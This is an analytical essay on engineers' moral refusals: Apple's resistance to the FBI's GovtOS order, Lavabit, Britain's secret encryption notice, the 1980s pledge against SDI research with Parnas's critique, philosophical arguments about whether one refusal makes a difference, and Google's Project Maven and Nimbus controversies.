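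Apple called the proposed software GovtOS. Erik Neuenschwander, its manager of privacy, estimated that six to ten engineers and other employees would have to spend much of their time on it for two to four weeks, according to CIO's *Apple spells out what it would take to comply*. They would work in a "hyper-secure isolation room". In its motion, quoted by emptywheel (2016), Apple admitted that the work was hard to estimate because nobody had done such a thing before.

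### One phone or many

Pym issued her order under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts make whatever orders are "necessary or appropriate" to do their job. The US Department of Justice's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) relied on a 1977 Supreme Court ruling that made a telephone company help investigate a gambling operation. The Court had considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether the investigators needed its help. The government argued that Apple had designed the phone, wrote software as part of its business, and was the only company that could sign the software. It also argued that Apple could keep GovtOS on its own premises and destroy it afterwards.

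The US Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) estimated that Apple could comply by assigning "as few as six of its 100,000 employees" for perhaps two weeks. Apple was more worried about later orders. It said that if other courts followed Pym, it would need full-time staff in a new "hacking" department (MacRumors, *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order*, 2016). It also argued that GovtOS was legally no different from software that tracked a phone's location or listened through its microphone (quoted in CIO, *Apple's latest legal filing*).

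Apple (2016) replied that the 1789 act only fills gaps in the courts' powers, and that Congress had so far refused to require companies to build such software. It also claimed that the order would violate its constitutional rights to free speech and due process. The government answered that nobody has a due process right "not to develop source code".

Comey weakened the government's claim that the case was about one phone when he told Congress that the broader question "goes far beyond phones or far beyond any case". But even if more orders followed, they wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Many would concern other murderers' phones, and each would need a warrant.

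The victims also had an interest in the evidence. Farook's online account showed that he had been in touch with some of the people he later killed, but its latest backup dated from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack. The phone might have shown what they said to each other after that, or whether anyone had helped him. Williams raised the possibility that actual victims count for more than hypothetical ones. If they do, that favours the FBI, because the bereaved families were real and nobody could yet name anyone GovtOS would harm. But nobody knew whether the phone held anything useful, and both killers were dead.

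### What the engineers said

Five days before the hearing, the *New York Times* published *Apple Encryption Engineers, if Ordered to Unlock iPhone, Might Resist* (Markoff, Benner and Chen, 2016), which drew on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former Apple employees. Some said engineers might balk at the work, and others said they might resign rather than weaken software they had helped to secure. Engadget's *NYT* (2016) quotes Jean-Louis Gassée, a former Apple engineering manager, wishing the government "good luck" if it tried to compel them.

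These were predictions, and some came from former Apple employees, who had nothing to lose. They show that refusal was a real possibility, but not how many engineers would have refused.

One person compared the order to asking a doctor to administer a lethal drug. The comparison rightly treats security engineering as a profession with its own purposes, which an outsider shouldn't be able to reverse. But a lethal drug kills the patient, while the FBI wanted to search a phone that a dead man had used, with its owner's permission. The engineers' objection makes more sense if the "patients" are all the other iPhone users, but that depends on whether GovtOS would have stayed on one phone, which was disputed.

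The engineers were in a much stronger position than George the chemist, whose laboratory had another candidate waiting. iClarified's *Apple Encryption Engineers Could Refuse or Quit If Ordered to Unlock iPhone* (2016) notes that Apple builds its products in small, specialised teams. The company would have had to draw the GovtOS group from several departments, and new recruits could hardly have learned the system in a few weeks. The engineers also had less to lose than George. *Apple Engineers Could Refuse to Comply With the FBI's Requests* says they would be fine if they had to leave, because technology companies were always looking for such people.

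Yet the government had a way to do without Apple's engineers. In a footnote to its reply, it pointed out that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, which would take less of its programmers' time. The FBI could then have hired its own programmers to write the software. Apple would have fought that demand even harder, but its engineers were irreplaceable only while it controlled the code and the key.

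It also mattered that GovtOS didn't exist yet. For years Apple had extracted data from locked phones running older software when courts ordered it to, and the US Department of Justice used this against the company, noting that it had not disputed any such order until the previous year. When a company can already do something easily, a court has less reason to call the work a burden, and the company has a harder time explaining why it helped before but won't now. Apple had stopped being able to help in this way when it redesigned the iPhone's operating system so that the company could no longer bypass the passcode. The engineers who made that change probably did more to keep the police out of phones than any of their colleagues could have done by resigning in 2016.

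Most people who refuse work on moral grounds have to defy their employer, but Apple agreed with its engineers. Neavling quotes its lawyers as telling the court that the order would be "a severe threat to the autonomy of Apple and its engineers". An engineer could therefore say the same thing to a newspaper without being punished by a manager.

Apple and its engineers both opposed the order, so it is hard to say what the engineers' warnings added. They may have helped Apple by suggesting that the work would be harder to organise than the government supposed. If Apple had lost its appeals, though, its interests would have diverged from those of its engineers, because it would have needed somebody to write the code and would have faced penalties for disobeying the court. The engineers could still have left, since the order was addressed to Apple and American courts do not normally force individuals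 to perform personal services. Only a defeat for Apple would have shown how many of them would have acted on their warnings.

### How the case ended

On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government told Pym that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. She suspended her order (The Intercept, 2016). The method worked, and the court withdrew the order after the government submitted a status report on 28 March (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016).

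Eleven days before the outside party's offer became public, the government told the court that "Apple alone" could remove the barriers, and it may well have believed this. The episode shows that people who think they are irreplaceable can be mistaken. Apple's engineers were right that nobody else could write GovtOS, but if they concluded from this that the phone couldn't be opened without them, they were wrong.

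Apple's resistance therefore didn't keep the FBI out of Farook's phone, but it did prevent the creation of a reusable tool, because Apple never wrote GovtOS. The government had said the software would work on only one phone, but Apple could have written the next version much more quickly. The resistance also prevented a precedent that other prosecutors could have cited. It didn't produce one in Apple's favour, so another government lawyer could try the same argument. Most of the credit for these results belongs to the company, whose legal challenge took up the five weeks in which the outside party came forward.

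Apple didn't know what method the FBI had found, so it couldn't fix the weakness the method used, which other iPhones might also have. In a 2018 essay cited by Martin (2026) in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, warned that hacking devices conflicts with demands that governments disclose the vulnerabilities they find. They favoured a proper debate about lawful access. Their point is fair against people who celebrate Apple's refusal without asking what the police do instead.

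### The man who closed his company

The day after the *New York Times* article, Elmer-DeWitt (2016) warned in *Will Apple Go the Way of Lavabit?* that this kind of resistance "doesn't end well" and told readers to ask Ladar Levison.

Levison owned Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas that Edward Snowden used. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one account and demanded the private key that protected the connections of all Lavabit's users, roughly 400,000 people. Levison offered to collect the data from the one account himself, but the government refused. After a judge ordered him to produce the key, he supplied it on paper in type too small to be usable. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he handed over an electronic copy. He then shut Lavabit down and told his users that he had been forced to choose between closing it and becoming "complicit in crimes against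 the American people". A court order barred him from telling them what the government had asked for.

An appeals court upheld the penalties in 2014, largely because Levison had not made his main arguments in time. The government cited that ruling in the footnote about Apple's source code and signing key.

Levison could prevent future surveillance through Lavabit because he owned it and nobody could replace him. Once he shut it down, there was no traffic left for the key to unlock. An Apple engineer who resigned would have left a company with 100,000 other employees. But Levison's customers, including those the FBI had no interest in, lost their email accounts, and he lost a business he had spent nearly ten years building. The FBI needed Apple's engineers to write new code, but it needed only a copy of Levison's key. His case also shows how little room the law leaves to refuse when the government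 demands something that already exists.

### The British notice

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides for demands like these. The government can serve a company with a technical capability notice, a secret order to change its services so that investigators can use their legal powers, according to a passage quoted in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026).

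Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can give the contents to police who have a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple can't read most of what they store. Britain issued a notice in January 2025 seeking access to the encrypted backups of American and British citizens, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*.

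The *Washington Post* revealed the demand in February, and Apple withdrew the feature from Britain the same month. The company said it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. Its support page lists ten kinds of data that new British users can no longer protect with the feature, including backups, photos and notes. Messages, health records and saved passwords are still end-to-end encrypted, so only users' own devices can decrypt them.

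It isn't clear whether Apple was refusing or complying. It declined to weaken the feature for customers elsewhere, and it wrote no equivalent of GovtOS. But it now holds the keys to new British users' backups, which is probably what the government wanted for those users, and Martin thinks Apple "effectively complied".

The engineers had much less power over this outcome than over GovtOS. Removing a menu option in one country takes no rare skill, so a resignation would hardly have delayed it. The person who made the change did less work than the GovtOS team would have, but the change affected the privacy of millions of people, while GovtOS was meant for one phone.

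President Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China", and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. American pressure seems to have achieved what Apple's withdrawal of the feature had not. Britain issued another notice that applied only to British customers, which the *Financial Times* dated to September 2025 and the Reuters report to July. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about state surveillance, dismissed Apple's original challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

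Throughout this time the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, accepted that position in February 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), mention a letter to the tribunal from two members of the US Congress, who said that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

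On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the government had served Apple with the notice, ruling that doing so would not damage national security. They have not published its contents or decided whether it is lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027. British customers who turned the feature on before February 2025 still have it. Apple can't switch it off for them because it doesn't have their keys. It plans to make them turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found no deadline as of late November.

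### Choosing under a secret order

The British government's case deserves a better answer than the promise never to build a backdoor. A government spokesperson gave Martin much the same argument based on search warrants as Comey had made. Police forces say end-to-end encryption hampers their work against child sexual abuse and other crimes. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

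In 2016 Apple asked the American courts to let the people and their representatives decide whether it could be ordered to write unlocking software. In Britain, Parliament did pass a law, the Investigatory Powers Act. An engineer who accepted Apple's American argument can't ignore the Act because she dislikes the result. But she can object that Parliament approved a general power, and that voters can't judge how ministers use it if they aren't allowed to know. Apple makes a different argument before the tribunal, questioning whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security a company offers at all, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than it needs to.

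Suppose an Apple engineer thinks the notice is wrong, and her manager assigns her part of the work. The Act forbids both Apple and its employees to reveal that the notice exists without the government's permission. She can object privately or resign, but she can't tell the public why. Her colleagues may not know there is anything to refuse, so her resignation is unlikely to encourage them to resign too. The engineers who spoke to the *New York Times* in 2016 could be fairly open because Pym's order was public, and each of them could read that others felt the same way.

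Secrecy also changes who deserves the blame. A company may tell only a few executives and lawyers about a notice and give the programmers what looks like an ordinary task. Programmers who have no reason to suspect anything are as blameless as Cisco's router programmer, and the few people who know about the notice bear more of the responsibility. Thompson would not accept that the people who knew had no choice, since they could resign or press the company to go to court, but the threat of legal penalties reduces their blame. If they think the notice is a legitimate decision by a democratic government, they will say they did nothing wrong.

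Engineers have more freedom before an order arrives. Apple had received no notice when its engineers decided to keep some customers' keys off its servers, and that decision still protects the British customers who had turned the feature on. If the tribunal decides that the Act covers a company's choice of security features, ministers could overrule such decisions for every new customer in Britain.

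## The pledge against missile defence research in the 1980s

In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois asked colleagues to promise in writing to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles, better known as "Star Wars". Within a year about 6,500 academics had signed. The signers knew who else was refusing and wanted everyone else to know too, unlike Apple's engineers, who spoke to a reporter one at a time about what they might do.

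### What the software had to do

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A proposed five-year, $26 billion research programme followed, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

*Summer Study 1985*, by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised SDI on computing, explains how little time a defence would have. A missile is hot, fragile and easy to see while its engines burn, but they burn for only a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once they re-enter the atmosphere, the defenders may have as little as 40 seconds to destroy them. SDI's planners wanted to attack the missiles and warheads at every stage, with weapons in orbit and on the ground.

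Software would have to detect the launch, work out where each missile was going, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit. *Star Wars*, an essay on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, quotes a *Science* article that estimated this would require up to 100 million lines of error-free code.

### Why Parnas left the panel

David Parnas was a leading software engineer who had consulted for the US Navy for years. In 1985 the SDI office put him on the nine-member computing panel at $1,000 a day (*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, The New York Times, 1985). He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays, which he later published. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas stressed that he did not object to weapons work in general. He had spent more than eight years on software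 for military aircraft.

Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes, it will hold eleven, because small changes in the load have small effects. A program has a vast number of separate states, and one unexpected input can make it do something completely different. Nobody can test every state, so programmers release software, see how it fails and repair it. Parnas said that the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

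The first realistic test of SDI's software would be a nuclear war, which would be over before programmers could fix any faults. They would have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's decoys looked like, and the enemy could change the decoys on the day of the attack. The attack would also destroy part of the computer network, and nobody could predict which part.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system, even if it happened to work. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that a country that can't trust its missile defence can't give up deterrence, so SDI would not achieve what Reagan had promised.

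He considered whether mathematicians could prove the software correct instead of testing it. The proofs he had seen by 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines. That limit was bound to rise, but even a proof of a much larger program would show only that it met its specification, and he argued that nobody could write a reliable specification for an attack that the enemy could still redesign.

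### The panel's answer

The rest of the panel reported in December 1985. They thought the software was feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years, but they agreed with parts of Parnas's case. They called battle management the "paramount" problem, criticised contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software as an accessory, and accepted that a full-scale test was impossible short of war.

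Their solution was to make the parts of the system depend less on one another, with groups of satellites fighting largely on their own under a central command. Tight coordination stops two weapons from shooting at the same target, among other things, but in some cases it improved performance by only about 20%, and it made the system much harder to test.

The Eastport Study Group also pointed out that nobody has ever tested America's whole nuclear arsenal. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect roughly the same success rate in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. Planners could come to trust a loosely coordinated defence in the same way, by testing its parts separately and simulating what the tests couldn't cover.

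This is a good answer to the worry about size and complexity. It is a weaker answer to the enemy's decoys, because a decoy that fools one satellite may fool every other satellite running the same program.

The panel also had a more modest goal than Reagan's. Its members did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect", and thought a defence would be useful if it left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A system that stopped half the warheads might do that, but it would not make nuclear weapons obsolete. Parnas had the better argument about the shield Reagan had described to the public, but the panel may have been right about the more limited defence.

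Some scientists also saw a moral case for building missile defences. About 90, including the physicist John Wheeler, joined a group whose spokesman told a Senate subcommittee that defending people against nuclear attack made good moral sense, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Deterrence works by threatening to kill millions of civilians. An engineer who could replace even part of that threat with missile defence would have a better moral justification for her work than most weapons designers have.

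Opponents answered that the Soviet Union would respond to a shield by building more missiles and better decoys. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 83% agreed that the Soviets could develop effective countermeasures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, paid for the survey, but a professional polling firm carried it out.

### Taking the money anyway

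Many scientists thought the shield would never work but that the research was worth funding. The same survey found that physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, yet supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles describes a Cornell electrical engineer, J. R. Shealy, who saw SDI as a way to pay for pioneering work on growing semiconductor crystals.

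In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) recalled that fellow scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real repeatedly told him "but it is good for my laboratory". He replied that military funding was a wasteful way to get good research, because the officials who handed out the money often couldn't judge the proposals. He added that nobody on his own panel had built battle-management software and that every member stood to profit if SDI continued.

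The other reply concerned honesty. Americans were paying for SDI because someone had offered them hope of protection. In 1985 Parnas asked whether it was honest to take their money without sharing that hope, but he said he was no expert on moral questions and left it open. He later took a firmer view, and his *SDI* (1988) is subtitled *A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. Stanford's *Obligations*, a summary of his position, lists three rules: professionals must take responsibility for their own actions, must not ignore ethical standards, and must make sure they are solving a real problem rather than just pleasing their superiors.

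This duty differs from the duty to avoid complicity because it applies even if using the weapon would not be wrong. Someone who wants a missile shield has as much reason as a pacifist to refuse payment for one that can't work. But the duty applies only to people who share Parnas's technical judgment. The panellists who believed in their decentralised design deceived nobody. Shealy's position is less clear. If he told the SDI office exactly what he was working on, the officials who presented such research to Congress as progress towards a shield bear more of the blame than he does.

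Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts because of his criticism, but he didn't. He said he would never work on nuclear weapons, but he would not rule out working on other weapons, because refusing to build them might sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies.

### The pledge

David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund drafted the Cornell petition, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman started the one at Illinois. Organisers later merged the two. The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

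In the pledge, whose text the American Physical Society has published, the signers called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that researchers who joined it would lend it their universities' prestige while it was seeking support in Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every funding application would imply a scientific endorsement, whatever disclaimers came with it. The drafters thus cared at least as much about the message to Congress as about depriving SDI of workers.

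Many physicists signed the pledge. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. In October a news report, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, reported that 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics at Princeton had signed. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) put Harvard's share at only a third. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments. That October, according to a newspaper report accompanying the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), the organisers claimed nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments.

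Engineers were less willing to sign the pledge. The director of Cornell's department of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of its faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit the programme, but they did not promise to refuse its money. They had little say over who funded their work, so for some, a pledge would have meant promising to resign.

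University signers also risked losing Pentagon funding. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he wasn't keen to fund even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims.

Some scientists thought that organised refusal harmed universities. In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Siekevitz quotes one critic, Ruina, who called such resistance "inimical to the fragile academic enterprise". Siekevitz partly agreed, but said that SDI's money was itself political and that scientists should be free to resist it and to tell others why. According to a Cornell vice-president, some opponents had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea. A pledge is easier to defend than a ban because it binds only the people who sign it. Even so, a graduate student whose supervisor had signed might not have felt free to apply for SDI funding.

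### What happened to the programme

The pledge didn't leave SDI short of researchers. Its science office had started recruiting academics in spring 1985 and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. A year later, Physics Today reported that SDI and the rest of the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed the pledge. Simon Worden, an SDI official, said that little of the programme's work was basic research and that only a small percentage of technical people had signed. He had an interest in playing the pledge down, but the evidence on Cornell's engineers supports his account.

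The pledge's effect on opinion is harder to judge. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll in January 1985, 62% of Americans thought a missile defence system could work. By November the figure was 58%, a drop that could be due to chance. Scientific societies may have been easier to persuade. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that members of the American Mathematical Society later voted, with 57% in favour, to refuse SDI their support.

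Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for. Physics Today reported in January 1987 that budget cuts had forced the programme's managers to narrow their research and shelve space-based lasers. The pledge gave sceptical members of Congress impressive numbers to cite, but they had other reasons to cut the budget, including a large federal deficit. The Union of Concerned Scientists was also campaigning against SDI, with a television advertisement in which a boy with a teddy bear looks up at the stars before an explosion.

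Technical doubts also grew. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society found that scientists would need a decade or more of research to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons would work as missile defences. Science News' *APS on SDI* (1987) carried the headline "Too Soon to Decide". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and two years later the Clinton administration closed SDI and concentrated on defences against shorter-range missiles.

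The pledge may therefore have helped to trim SDI's budget in the mid-1980s, but nobody can say by how much. The end of the Cold War did far more to stop the programme, and would probably have stopped it even if nobody had signed.

### One refusal among a hundred

If it is hard to show that 6,500 signatures made a difference, a single signer might well wonder why she should sign. A hypothetical weapons laboratory employs 100 engineers, can't replace those who leave (unlike George's), and must stop work if 30 of them refuse. If five refuse, the work goes on, so none of them has changed anything. If 60 refuse, the work stops, but it would still have stopped if any one of them had kept working.

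The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither person alone made a difference, but together they killed him. Like Thompson, Parfit would therefore reject the excuse that the work would have continued anyway. His argument is about contributing to harm, so it won't persuade an engineer who cares only about results.

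In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens suffer on farms, but every 25th triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, or one chicken on average. More generally, if *n* people act and one of their acts triggers a harm of size *B*, each person's expected harm is *B*/*n*, so the size of the harm makes up for the small chance of triggering it.

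Mark Budolfson thinks this argument gets the probability wrong. His paper *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 extra the next month. Kagan's reasoning implies that each buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000. But sales never come close to 18,000, so the real chance is almost zero. The chance depends mainly on how far the expected total is from the threshold.

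The laboratory shows how much this matters. One engineer's refusal is decisive only if exactly 29 of the other 99 refuse. If each of them refuses independently with probability *p*, the chance of that is

C(99, 29) × *p*^29 × (1 − *p*)^70,

where C(99, 29) is the number of ways to choose 29 people from 99.

| Probability that each of the others refuses | Others expected to refuse | Chance that one refusal is decisive |
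|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 10 | About 1 in 18 million |
| 0.2 | About 20 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | About 30 | 8.7% |
| 0.4 | About 40 | 0.8% |

Kagan's formula would give 1% in every row. That would be right if the engineer knew nothing about her colleagues, so that every number of other refusals from 0 to 99 was equally likely. Budolfson is right that she usually knows more, but knowing more can also raise the chance. At 0.3, the chance is almost nine times what Kagan's formula gives.

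She also needs to be very sure of her pessimism before she relies on it. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 0.3. Her chance of being decisive is then about 0.9%, and nearly all of that comes from the case she thinks unlikely, where *p* is 0.3.

The real pledge also had something like a threshold, because its organisers publicised the departments where a majority had signed. At Illinois, a majority required 37 signatures and 53 people signed, so any one of them could have declined to sign without changing the majority.

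Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, doubts that there is always a threshold to reach. Kagan discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, adapted from one of Parfit's examples. Each switch adds so little current that the victim can't feel the difference, but together they cause terrible pain. Kagan believes that some switch must still make a difference that matters. Nefsky replies that he hasn't shown this, since the pain may get worse overall without getting worse at any single step. SDI's scientific reputation may have suffered in the same way. Six thousand signatures damaged it more than six would have, but perhaps no single signature made it worse.

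Nefsky holds that people can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, as long as their contribution isn't superfluous. Walsh accepts this but denies that it is enough to create a moral obligation. Nefsky's view does at least give a signer who cares about SDI's reputation a reason to sign that doesn't depend on their signature being decisive.

### Why it helps to refuse in public

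In practice, engineers influence one another, but the table treats their decisions as separate and secret. Suppose each of the other 99 has a 0.2 probability of refusing. If one engineer refuses and nobody hears about it, the chance that the work stops rises from about 1.0% to 1.8%. If the news persuades an average of one more colleague, the chance rises to 3.2%, and if it persuades an average of five, to 19%. Most of the effect of her refusal may therefore come from the colleagues it persuades.

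Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, is the best-known lone refusal of the nuclear age. It could not encourage anyone at the laboratory to follow him, because he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The others carried on, and the bomb was ready the following July. Leaving freed him to spend decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He published his full account in the summer of 1985, when the pledge began.

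A public list can also correct mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think. In Abdalla and colleagues' study, 30% of students had a concern about military work, but the students thought that only 17% of their field shared it. If the same percentages refused the work, an engineer at the imaginary laboratory who believed the lower figure would put her chance of being decisive at about 1 in 1,100, when it was really about 1 in 12. Engineers who would each refuse if enough others did are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and they need to know how many others would do the same.

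A list can also discourage people. If only six names appear on it after a month, everyone else will conclude that hardly anyone is refusing, and an official like Hicks will know whom to stop funding. Organisers can reduce both risks by keeping the names private until enough people have signed.

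## Google and military AI, from the 2018 petition to the 2026 resignations

In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse drone video. On 1 June Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. This was a clearer result than the pledge against Star Wars had, and people still cite the petition as proof that engineers can stop military work if they refuse together. But the employees stopped only Google's part of the work. Maven continued under another contractor, and in 2026 American forces used a far larger version in a war with Iran. That April Google signed a new military contract, although more than 600 of its staff had asked it not to.

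### What Maven did with drone video

Military drones record more video than analysts can watch. According to The Washington Times (2018), the Department of Defense launched Maven in April 2017 so that software could go through the footage first. Google supplied machine learning and engineers to help the software pick out people and objects, according to an AFP article carried by SpaceWar. Human analysts would then check the results.

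Google described this as non-offensive work because the software only flagged images for human review. The petition's signers called it a "customized AI surveillance engine" in *We work for Google* (2018), their letter as printed in the *Guardian*. Both descriptions could be accurate. Labelling a video frame does not itself hurt anyone, but an analyst may pass the label to an officer who orders a strike. A supporter of the drone programme could argue that better labels might stop a crew from mistaking a farmer's truck for a fighter's.

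The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to promise publicly that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They knew that managers would point to Google's rivals. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they admitted that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, but argued that their participation "doesn't make this any less risky for Google". This reply is about Google's reputation, so it doesn't really answer the replaceability argument, which is about what happens to the people under the drones. Another line of the letter, which appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, is stronger: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." By that reasoning, Google would share the blame with the Pentagon, whoever else might have taken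 the contract.

The letter also warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent". About a dozen employees resigned, which made the warning more believable. More than a thousand academics signed a letter of support, and a group of students backed the staff in a petition hosted by MoveOn.

The refusal would have had to spread to other suppliers to affect Maven itself. *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, tried this with a petition asking Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay away from Pentagon contracts. The petition had only a little over 300 signatures by the time the students wrote theirs.

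### What Google gave up

Six days after announcing its exit from Maven, Google published a set of AI principles. Its list of "Applications we will not pursue" included weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google also said that it would keep working with the military, as sociologist Antonio Casilli noted in casilli.fr's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* (2018). The signers had got Google out of Maven, but not the promise they sought that it would never build warfare technology. It isn't even clear that the new principles would have ruled out Maven, because software that labels video isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, and it is debatable whether it "directly" facilitates injury.

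The principles had some effect. Later in 2018, Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

### What happened to Maven

Palantir, a data-analysis company whose executives regard such work as a duty, took over as Maven's best-known contractor. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the company won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands. The system combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up choosing and striking targets.

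*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. The Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley was promoting his own department's system, and the figure doesn't show how many of those strikes would have happened without it.

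Maven is also becoming hard to remove. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now serves logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* (Wakeman, 2026) describes an August Pentagon memo covering $244 million of work. The memo urged agencies to find ways of working with Palantir and skipped the usual procedure for justifying a contract without competition.

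There is no good evidence that Google's exit delayed any of this. Google's contract ran into 2019, so the Pentagon had months of notice, and other companies were already working on the project. Even if the Pentagon had lost a year, it would have made up the time long before the war with Iran. In terms of the labour-market arithmetic, the Pentagon wanted Maven enough to pay almost anything to replace Google.

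The comparison is not quite fair to the petitioners, because they were objecting to software that labelled video. Today's Maven does far more, and Google might never have built anything like it. But this also makes the older chemist's warning to George more pressing. If Google had stayed, its managers would have had to develop Maven while employing 4,000 people who objected to it. The work went instead to a company where such objections carried much less weight.

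### Nimbus and the dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to a particular part of the government. Documents leaked in October 2025 indicated that both companies had also agreed to use a secret code to alert Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israel's data.

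Google has said that Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that the Ministry of Defense could use Google Cloud's full set of AI tools, including face detection and object tracking. Both accounts can be true, because a customer may be able to use a service for work it wasn't sold for. Breese also cites a 2024 *New York Times* report as evidence that the ministry used these tools to identify Palestinians. That report was about Google Photos, a free product that anyone can use, together with an Israeli company's facial-recognition software, so ending Nimbus would not have affected the use it described.

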